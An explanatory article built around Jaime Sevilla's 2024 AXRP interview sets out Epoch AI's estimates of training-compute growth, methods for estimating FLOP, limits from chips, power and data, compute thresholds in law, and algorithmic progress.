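# Jaime Sevilla's 2024 AXRP interview on AI compute trends and forecasting

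## How fast is training compute growing, and how does Epoch AI know?

Jaime Sevilla directs Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that gathers data on AI development and uses them to forecast where the field is going. On 4 October 2024 the podcast AXRP published Daniel Filan's interview with him, *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. Sevilla says Epoch grew out of his frustration as a doctoral student that people around him thought AI would matter enormously, yet hardly anyone had measured its trends, apart from a 2018 post by OpenAI. He and Pablo Villalobos, now a colleague, began recording the size of the models in about a hundred important papers and the resources that had gone into them. The list became a database, and Epoch AI, which started in 2021, now keeps records of more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950.

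Sevilla's figures date from mid-2024, as the interview was recorded some months before it was published. In it he mentions GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and says Epoch was still looking into the limits on chips and electricity. Epoch published its report on those limits that August.

Sevilla said that the training compute of notable AI models grows about fourfold every year. He put this growth first when Filan asked which numbers a person should memorise to understand AI progress. Training compute is the total amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

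People in the field write 5e25 for a 5 followed by 25 zeros, and they measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Fourfold growth each year is about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Sevilla said that AI chips become about 35% more efficient each year and that compute grows roughly five times as fast. Filan got twelve times, apparently by dividing 4 by 0.35. Because growth compounds, the rates should be compared in orders of magnitude a year, which are 0.60 for compute and 0.13 for chip efficiency, a ratio of 4.6.

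### How to estimate a model's compute

Some developers publish the training compute of their models. When they don't, Epoch AI estimates it, mainly by two methods. *Estimation*, a page of its database's documentation, explains both.

One is to count the operations. A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training sets them by having the model predict text one token at a time, a token being about 80% of a word on average. Each prediction costs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which costs twice as much again. Two plus four makes six:

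training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the model goes through the same text several times, each pass counts. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 3.8e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, which by this formula corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The other way starts from the machines:

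training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for each other, and large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's image model iGPT-L, which took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. A V100 can do 1.25e14 FLOP per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilisation the training compute was about 8.1e21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation.

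The public often has neither set of inputs for the most important models. Sevilla gave the example of Gemini Ultra, which Google released in December 2023. Epoch first estimated its training compute by guessing how many TPUs, Google's own AI chips, the company had used and for how long. It then made a second estimate from the scores Google had published on standard benchmarks, extrapolating from the scores and compute of earlier models on each one. The two estimates were close, and Epoch settled on 5e25 FLOP. Sevilla said the figure could be off by a factor of five, so the true value could be anywhere from 1e25 to 2.5e26 FLOP.

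The agreement between the two estimates is some evidence for both, since one is based on Google's hardware and the other on the model's benchmark performance. However, the benchmark method is known to overestimate the compute of models with unusually good training methods. Epoch AI later tested it on models whose compute was known, holding out each one in turn, and found an average error of a factor of 2.2, with most errors between 1.1 and 5. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0e24.

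Errors of this size have little effect on a long trend. Gemini Ultra used about nine orders of magnitude more training compute than the largest 2010 model in Epoch's data, and a factor of five is only 0.7 orders of magnitude. The errors do matter for trends over two or three years, as the intervals below show.

### The growth rate and its tests

Sevilla and Edu Roldán measured the trend for Epoch AI in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, using data up to May 2024. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time, separately for notable models and frontier models. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, sets a record on a recognised benchmark, has historical importance or has many users. A frontier model ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

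| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Frontier | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Frontier, with them | after 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1 to 7.3 |

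Growth in the training compute of frontier models slowed around 2018. Sevilla and Roldán suggest, without much confidence, that researchers had until then been running small experiments on hardware that could do far more, and that they needed large dedicated clusters to go beyond about 1e22 FLOP. Training compute for language models as a group grew much faster, at 9.5x a year from 2017, but they started far below the largest systems and were catching up.

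The estimate of how much frontier growth slowed depends on whether the sample includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs from DeepMind that spent most of their compute on simulated games. Including both lowers the recent rate to 3.3x. That figure now looks obsolete, because Epoch AI's newer table of notable models, which runs to September 2025, puts the two programs at 3.4e20 and 6.5e20 FLOP. Each is less than a tenth of the compute used for a 2016 translation system, which is too little to affect the frontier trend.

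Sevilla and Roldán checked growth rates of 4x and 5x a year by projecting forward from GPT-3, the largest model at the start of the decade, which came out in late May 2020 and took 3e23 FLOP to train. At 4x a year, training compute would reach 1e25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4e25 by December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. At 5x a year, it would reach 3e25 and 8e25 by the same dates. Epoch's estimates for the two models, 2e25 and 5e25, fall between the two projections.

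This is less impressive than it looks, because the growth rates come from data that include both models. Epoch AI therefore repeated the exercise using only data from before GPT-3. In that data, training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Carried forward to December 2023, those rates give about 2e25 and 3e26 FLOP, so a careful forecaster in June 2020 would have had a fifteen-fold range that contained the right answer. Daniel Kokotajlo did better in a story that Filan recalled from about 2021, which imagined the next few years of AI and had the best model of 2024 taking 5e25 FLOP.

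Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is a fairer test. It came out 1.6 years after Gemini Ultra, and over that time growth of 4x a year would lead to about 4.5e26 FLOP and 5x a year to about 6.5e26. Epoch AI's table lists Grok 4 at 5.0e26. Refitting the trend to all the models in the table gives growth of 4.7x a year for notable systems.

The dates are approximate because Epoch uses each model's public release, since outsiders seldom know when training began. With compute growing 4x a year, a one-month delay corresponds to a 12% difference in compute. Sevilla also warned that the models companies are testing internally may be two to four times as large as those on the market, equivalent to six months to a year of growth.

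### Why the line is so straight

The largest part of the growth in training compute comes from companies spending more each year, and better chips explain only a small part. Companies choose how much to spend, so there is no obvious reason for their budgets to rise so evenly. Sevilla told Filan that the question of why they do keeps him awake at night, and he offered two guesses.

He took the first from an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Scaling a model is partly an art, and a very large run can go badly wrong. A developer who scales up in steps learns which techniques still work at each size and risks less money on a failure.

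His second guess is that developers benefit from waiting, because the same money buys more training later. Training GPT-2 cost perhaps $100,000 in 2019 and a small fraction of that five years later. Filan called this effect a reverse interest rate. The two guesses explain why nobody scales up a thousandfold at once, but not why the pace should be 4x rather than 2x or 8x, and Sevilla did not claim to have an authoritative answer.

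For the ten largest models at any time since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a training run grew by 1.69x a year, the length of runs by 1.53x and the speed of each chip by 1.41x. On a log scale, these account for about 41%, 33% and 27% of their combined growth. Multiplied together, the three rates give only 3.6x a year, compared with 4.2x when Epoch measures compute directly. Epoch attributes the gap to missing data, because it doesn't know all three quantities for every model. Utilisation may also have risen by 1.1x a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models. In the interview, Sevilla had counted longer runs among the less important factors, but a third of the growth is more than that suggests.

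Growth in the length of training runs also has a natural limit. Sevilla compared a ten-year training run to the first effort to sequence human DNA, which, as he remembered it, lost to a later project with better technology. Suppose a run must finish on a given date and keeps the chips and methods it began with. If it lasts L years, the amount of computation rises in proportion to L, but starting earlier means using worse chips and methods, which multiplies the total by e^(−gL), where g is the yearly rate of improvement. The product L × e^(−gL) is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is about 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

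That is Epoch's central figure, with a range from 6.1 to 14.2 months. It is consistent with Sevilla's guess to Filan that runs of about 100 days might become two or perhaps three times as long. Runs of the largest language models have been lengthening by 1.4x a year since 2020 and would reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch's range is August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 4.2x a year to about 2.7x, unless developers made up the difference, for example by buying chips faster.

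### What Epoch can no longer see

All of this depends on knowing how much compute the largest models used, and companies now disclose much less than they did. In the interview, Sevilla regretted this but granted that such figures are useful to competitors. Disclosure has since declined further, and Epoch AI's table contains no closed language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google after February 2025. xAI may be at the top simply because outsiders know more about it than about those companies.

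The benchmark method used to fill such gaps, but it no longer works for many of the newest systems. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores depend partly on this computation at the time of use, so a high score no longer indicates a particular amount of training. Epoch AI therefore gives no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where it does give figures, they can differ considerably. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, has a figure of 6.4e25 FLOP in that list and 2.1e26 in the table of notable models.

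Each full generation of GPT had taken about a hundred times the compute of the one before, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a shift from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, to post-training, which then improves it at particular kinds of task. Pre-training had usually taken a hundred times as much compute as post-training. With new reasoning techniques, a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve what previously took $200 million and $2 million respectively.

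OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the data and the spare compute for experiments, and was short of time because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers expected a GPT-5. OpenAI was also short of hardware. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 1e27 FLOP, which would have continued the old pattern, could have tied up about half of them for three months.

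Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and training still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But the link between the trend in training compute and the state of the art weakened. The largest training runs kept growing at about 5x a year, while most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Epoch expected the best models to follow the trend again, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training, and the gains that needed little compute would run out.

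OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but Epoch AI's published figures do not show whether that forecast was right. In September 2026, Epoch still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still says that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, though there is little recent evidence for that rate.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a larger estimate of about 1e27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and for an OpenAI model code-named Spud. This estimate also uses the hardware formula: 200,000 H100 chips at 2e15 FLOP per second each, running for three months at 40% utilisation, come to about 1.3e27 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, gives the same figure, probably for Mythos 5.

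The 4x line from Gemini Ultra passes 1.3e27 in April 2026 and the 5x line in December 2025, so models of that size in 2026 would be on the trend or a little below it. They would also be earlier than You expected, since he told Transformer that he foresaw no new pre-training run of 1e27 before 2027. The estimate deserves only modest weight. Its inputs describe what a leading company could have afforded, and nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI knows what they actually ran. It also uses the chips' speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice their speed at the older 16-bit kind, and Epoch counts an operation the same at either precision. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute figures for recent models.

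### Compute thresholds in law

When Filan asked whose decisions Epoch's work had changed, Sevilla pointed to policymakers. Compute suits regulation because officials can measure it and deny people access to it, but they must choose a threshold. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI placed extra requirements on models above 1e26 FLOP. Sevilla suspected, but did not know for certain, that its drafters had looked at Epoch's data and picked a level that no model had reached but that companies might attempt within about a year.

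President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch's data trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 1e25 FLOP, for identifying general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". The duties for their developers began to apply in August 2025. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the European threshold.

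If compute keeps growing, more models will exceed a fixed threshold every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators would have to supervise all of them or keep raising the threshold.

Raising the compute threshold would not help with the problem GPT-5 exposed. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, notes that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so one number described a model fairly well. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reasoning training and for synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. If a large model produces the training data for a small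 one, a regulator has to decide whether to count the large model's compute towards the small one's total.

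## Could chips, power or data stop the growth?

At 4x a year, training compute grows about a thousandfold in five years, so something it depends on will eventually run short. Filan asked Sevilla when the world would run out of computers, and they worked out a rough answer.

### Chips

The chips for large training runs come through a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. Sevilla told Filan that each company had about 90% of its market, and that TSMC was turning out about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips a year. An H100 can do about 1e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and a typical large run of 100 days lasts a little under 1e7 seconds. If one developer had a whole year's output:

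1e6 chips × 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e7 s = 1e28 FLOP

This assumes full utilisation. With a more realistic 35 to 40% and the exact number of seconds, the result is 3.0e27 to 3.5e27 FLOP. That is 60 to 70 times the compute of Gemini Ultra, and growth of 4x a year from that model would reach it around the end of 2026. If production had stayed at a million chips a year, a training run on the trend line would by now need all of that production.

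Sevilla expected chip production to rise, but he described several constraints. TSMC prints circuits on silicon wafers, then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. In 2024 TSMC was short of machines for that second step, called advanced packaging, and Sevilla thought memory could run short next. TSMC had plenty of wafers, since Nvidia's chips took up only about 5% of its advanced production. If AI chips took a much larger share, growth would depend on the supply of lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the advanced kind. TSMC also had commercial reasons for caution, since favouring Nvidia could drive away other customers and demand for AI might not last.

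Sevilla guessed from the 5% share that output could rise tenfold, to 10 million chips a year. At full utilisation, those chips would allow a training run of 1e29 FLOP, or perhaps 1e30 with better chips and some stockpiling.

Sevilla was right about the bottlenecks. Packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. Lithography is therefore still some way from being the limit.

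Measured in computing power, the tenfold increase came quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so manufacturers added about 13 million that year. Production therefore passed Sevilla's 10 million a year within about 18 months of his guess. The estimate includes chips designed by Google and Amazon, and it compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a newer chip can count as several H100s.

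Those 13 million H100-equivalents, running for 100 days at 35 to 40% utilisation, could do about 4e28 FLOP, some 80 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The world has many more chips than any known training run has used, so a developer is limited mainly by how many it can obtain and connect.

The largest known site, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is more than the annual world output in Sevilla's calculation. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year, a little slower than the growth in training compute. World supply is growing even more slowly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but since 2024 it has grown 2.5x a year, according to Epoch AI.

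### Data

Sevilla's other calculation concerned text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the error is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. If the public web holds 400 trillion tokens, the best model to train on it has 20 trillion parameters. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token then gives:

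6 × 2e13 parameters × 4e14 tokens = 4.8e28 FLOP

This is the 5e28 FLOP that Sevilla and Filan arrived at. Under the 20-token rule the number of parameters is always the number of tokens divided by 20, so the formula simplifies to:

training compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

Doubling the data allows four times the compute, so if compute grows 4x a year, the amount of text needed doubles each year.

Filan's question came from *Will we run out of data?*, a paper by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch. He summarised it as finding that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers will be training on all of it around 2028. By the formula above, 300 trillion tokens are enough for only 2.7e28 FLOP, and reaching 5e28 FLOP requires the 400 trillion tokens that Sevilla used.

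The stock of data is very uncertain. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI's August 2024 study of the limits on training compute, estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion for existing collections such as Common Crawl, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data. Because training compute scales with the square of the data, that thirtyfold range in tokens becomes a 900-fold range in compute, from 3e27 to 2.7e30 FLOP.

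Developers don't always follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter either. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on about 39. A smaller model trained on more text takes less compute to run, but this approach uses up the data sooner. At 40 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens would be enough for only 2.4e28 FLOP of training.

Filan noticed that if compute keeps growing at 4x or 5x a year, it will reach 5e28 FLOP between 2028 and 2030, just when the text is due to run out. Starting from Gemini Ultra, it would reach that level in April 2028 at 5x and December 2028 at 4x. Filan asked whether the timing was a coincidence or followed from developers training their models in roughly the optimal way. Sevilla called it a coincidence, but he was thinking of a different match, between the largest run that the web's text allows and the largest that a year's chips allow, which are unrelated. The match in dates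 does seem to follow from near-optimal training, because if developers keep to a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, their compute and their datasets must reach the limit together.

Sevilla did not expect data to stop the growth. Developers had so far relied on text that was easy to collect, some of it put together by software engineers in their spare time. Once that text ran short, companies would have a strong reason to find more data.

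Sevilla thought images and video might triple the available training data. Compute can grow with the square of the data, so this would allow about ten times the compute, or a year and a half of growth at 4x a year. Epoch's August study gives the same multiples, but its central estimates imply smaller ones. It estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, with each image or second equivalent to about 22 tokens of text. The resulting 440 trillion tokens would nearly double a text stock of 500 trillion and allow about 3.5 times the compute. The figure of 22 is a rough guess within a range of 2 to 290.

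Models could also generate training data. Sevilla recalled that OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or nearly 40 trillion a year, so ten years of output would be as large as the web. The difficulty is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of other models get worse. Sevilla said nobody understood it well yet. Epoch's study found promising signs that developers could avoid it, but the overall evidence was mixed, and the study's projections left out synthetic data.

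The study estimated how much compute synthetic data would require. Suppose a developer uses its current model to write the training data for a new one, which will be trained with ten times the compute. Under the 20-token rule, the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters (the square root of ten), so training it takes 6 × 3.2 ≈ 19 operations per token for every parameter of the old model. The old model normally needs two operations per parameter to write a token, but its text has to be good enough to teach a better model. Epoch had found that letting a model reason step by step improves its output about as much as ten times the training compute would, but takes ten times the compute to run. Writing the data therefore takes about 20 operations per token for every parameter of the old model, almost the same as the training. Synthetic data would roughly double the total compute needed,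 if the method works at this scale, which nobody had shown.

Sevilla was most hopeful about problems with a definite right answer. A model can attempt many problems in mathematics or programming, a program can check the results, and the developer can train the next model on the correct answers. His example was AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that learned from synthetic data to solve olympiad geometry problems. The method works because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. If the check is unreliable, more attempts eventually stop improving the data.

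Developers have since made training on problems with checkable answers a central part of building reasoning models. The best score on Epoch's index of many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since those models appeared, while models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The training method may not explain all of the difference, because reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Still, the comparison supports Sevilla's view that a shortage of web text would not by itself stop progress.

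### Power, and the ceilings for 2030

In an August 2024 study, Epoch asked how large a training run could be in 2030 if only one input were scarce. For each input, it estimated how much would exist by then and what share one company could get.

| Limit | Expected supply for one run | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
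| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | not a matter of supply | 3e30 to 1e32 |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through a model's layers and between its chips. Models train on text in batches, and each batch has to finish before the next can start. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so beyond a certain size a training run cannot finish in a reasonable time, however many chips it uses.

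Epoch concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Compute growth of 4x a year from Gemini Ultra would reach that size in six years, and the jump from GPT-4 would be as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power would be the first limit, followed by chips. By the square rule, such a run would also need about 800 trillion tokens, more than the indexed web held in 2024.

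The study derived the power requirement from Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, of which 700 are for the chip itself and the rest for networking, other processors and cooling, so the whole cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected three savings:

- Chips would do about four times as much computation per watt by 2030.
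- Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double that.
- Runs would last three times as long, spreading the work over more days.

Together, these savings reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would then need 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 208 times as much power as Llama's, or about 5.6 GW, which Epoch rounded to 6. US data centres used a total of about 20 GW on average at the time. The third saving is the least certain. If runs stayed at Llama's 72 days, the requirement would be about 17 GW.

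Epoch thought the best-supplied company might get about 8 GW for one training run in 2030, if it could use several sites. New gas plants take under two years to build, and by 2030 power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. But transmission lines take about ten years, and new plants had recently waited five years on average for a connection to the grid.

So far power has grown fast enough. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, and outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. That is about as much as Epoch's 2030 training run needs, though it is spread over many sites and also has to serve customers. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

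Training across distant sites would make it easier to find the power, and Google appears to have trained Gemini Ultra in more than one data centre. Each site can process its own part of a batch, but all of them must exchange results before the next batch starts. Epoch imagined an 11,000 km loop of fibre linking data centres across the United States. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go round it, and each exchange needs two circuits, so a 300-day run could fit about 240 million exchanges, enough for 6e31 FLOP.

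The amount of data in each exchange is a tighter limit. With a single 2024 network switch, a model of 16 trillion parameters would need about five seconds for each exchange, and the largest possible run would be about 3e28 FLOP. Installing many switches in parallel, and using the faster ones likely by 2030, would raise that to between 3e29 and 2e31 FLOP. Extra fibre and switches cost little compared with the chips, so Epoch did not expect distance to be the main obstacle.

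### Money, time and customers

The August study did not settle whether anyone would pay for such a run, which would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. By 2026 Epoch treated money as the main limit. The leading developers have been increasing their computing power faster than the world total has grown, which they can do only by taking a larger share of that total.

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Epoch estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running, so the five companies' combined total of about 6.1 million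 was between 38 and 51% of those in use.

To show how long AI companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's total, Epoch AI supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of that total and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x. They would reach 80% within five years. If the total's growth slowed to 2.5x a year, the current rate for new chips, they would reach 80% in about three years.

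After that, the largest developers could grow only as fast as world production. Epoch calculated that for production to keep growing 4x a year, capital spending would have to more than double annually, even with chips' performance per dollar improving. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49% a year, the recent rate, spending would have to grow about 2.7x a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. If spending grew 2.7x a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of what the world economy now produces. Epoch thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

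Companies have not yet run short of money. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or outside finance. A case study of Anthropic that August still found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would still add new, better chips every year.

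Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. A new chip factory takes four to five years. On average, each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between the decision to invest and the finished product. Investors who want to see returns before they commit more must wait longer at each step. Epoch calculated that this would push back the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The slowdown isn't visible yet, since OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

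Running models for users, called inference, takes chips that could otherwise be used for training. In the interview, Sevilla described an argument by his colleague Ege Erdil that a company should divide its compute about equally between the two. A developer can train a smaller model for longer to get the same performance with less compute for inference, and the total compute needed is lowest when training and inference use about equal amounts. Sevilla suspected that OpenAI was close to this balance but wanted more evidence. Epoch has since estimated that in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training.

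Demand from users may upset that balance. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Sevilla estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a large open model, Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text the model has to read for each request. They found this capacity growing 3.4x a year, while the number of tokens users consume seemed to be growing about 10x. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how large the models behind those tokens are, and small models need far less computing power. But rental prices for AI chips had already risen by about 30% that year.

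A company that is short of chips has to choose between serving customers today and training its next model. In estimating its ceilings for 2030, Epoch assumed that 80% of a company's chips would be free for training, which is more than OpenAI's even split between customers and research allows. Experiments also take up much of the research half, and in 2024 they used more of it than the final training runs did. If only a quarter of a company's chips were available for its largest run, a run of 2e29 FLOP would shrink to about 6e28. With training compute growing 4x a year, that is a delay of about ten months.

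## How much progress comes from better algorithms?

A developer that cannot get more chips can still train a better model by using its chips more efficiently. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold every year, which was the second number Sevilla told Filan to memorise. Researchers call these savings algorithmic progress, and they come from better model designs, training methods and data. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the savings since some base year. Training compute grows 4x a year and methods improve 3x, so effective compute grows 12x a year.

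### Where the 3x comes from

Sevilla took the figure from a study he co-wrote, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The study gathered results for more than 400 language models that researchers had tested on three standard collections of text. About 231 of the models, from 2012 to 2023, had all the details the analysis needed.

The study used a regression that predicts a model's error from its size, its amount of training data and its year of publication. If newer models have lower errors than older ones of the same size and with the same amount of data, the study attributes the difference to better methods. The more obvious approach would be to measure how much compute it took each year to reach a fixed level of performance, but hardly anyone has run that experiment.

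Its starting point was the scaling law from the Chinchilla study:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is never perfectly predictable. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, at rates set by the exponents a and b.

Filan had thought of scaling laws as facts of nature, and wondered what was left for better methods to improve. Sevilla answered that each law holds only for one design and one way of training. The study allows for better methods by replacing N and D with larger "effective" values, where t is the number of years since the base year:

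effective N = N × e^(gt)

effective D = D × e^(ht)

Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. If better methods made each parameter worth 1.5 old ones and each token worth two, a model would perform as if it had three times the compute. Multiplying N by m has the same effect as dividing A by m^a, so better methods lower A and B in this formula and leave the exponents unchanged.

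Sevilla remembered choosing among 14 equations. The paper lists 15 and reports tests of about 90 variants in all, which left out one data point at a time and predicted it from the rest. The chosen equation was not clearly better than the others. One predicted very slightly better, but it was more complicated and gave a separate rate of progress for each collection of text.

With the chosen equation, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Rounding to eight months gives an efficiency gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8x a year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or roughly 1.5x to 64x a year.

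Filan also asked whether AI was improving mainly through compute or through algorithms. According to the study, training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, while better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 22,000. That second figure is an extrapolation, as no pair of models in the data shows a compute saving even half that large. A separate breakdown attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance to compute and data.

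Sevilla's other evidence was an anecdote. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had just trained an equivalent of GPT-2 for about $700, and guessed that the original had cost about $100,000 five years earlier. By those figures, the cost fell 143-fold, or 2.7x a year, but this reflects hardware prices as well as algorithms, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears. If chips gave 35% more computation per dollar each year, they account for a factor of 4.5. That leaves a factor of 32, or 2.0x a year, part of which may come from running the chips closer to their peak speed.

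*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites another estimate based on prices, but this one removes the effect of hardware. It was calculated from the prices of open models and is about 3x a year. The same source cites a guess of 4x by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

### Do better methods help large models more?

A single rate of progress makes sense only if a new method saves small and large models the same fraction of their compute. Sevilla called this assumption "arguably unrealistic" and described scale dependence as "the bane of my existence". The transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, may be no better than older networks at small sizes but far better at large ones. Such a difference would change the exponents in the scaling law. The 2024 study tried equations with changing exponents, but they predicted about as well as the chosen one, so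 its data could not show whether the savings depend on scale.

Sevilla told Filan that he knew of no systematic study of this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues carried one out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most cut compute by less than a factor of two. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold saving for small models. From 2012 to 2023, that averages at most 1.5x a year.

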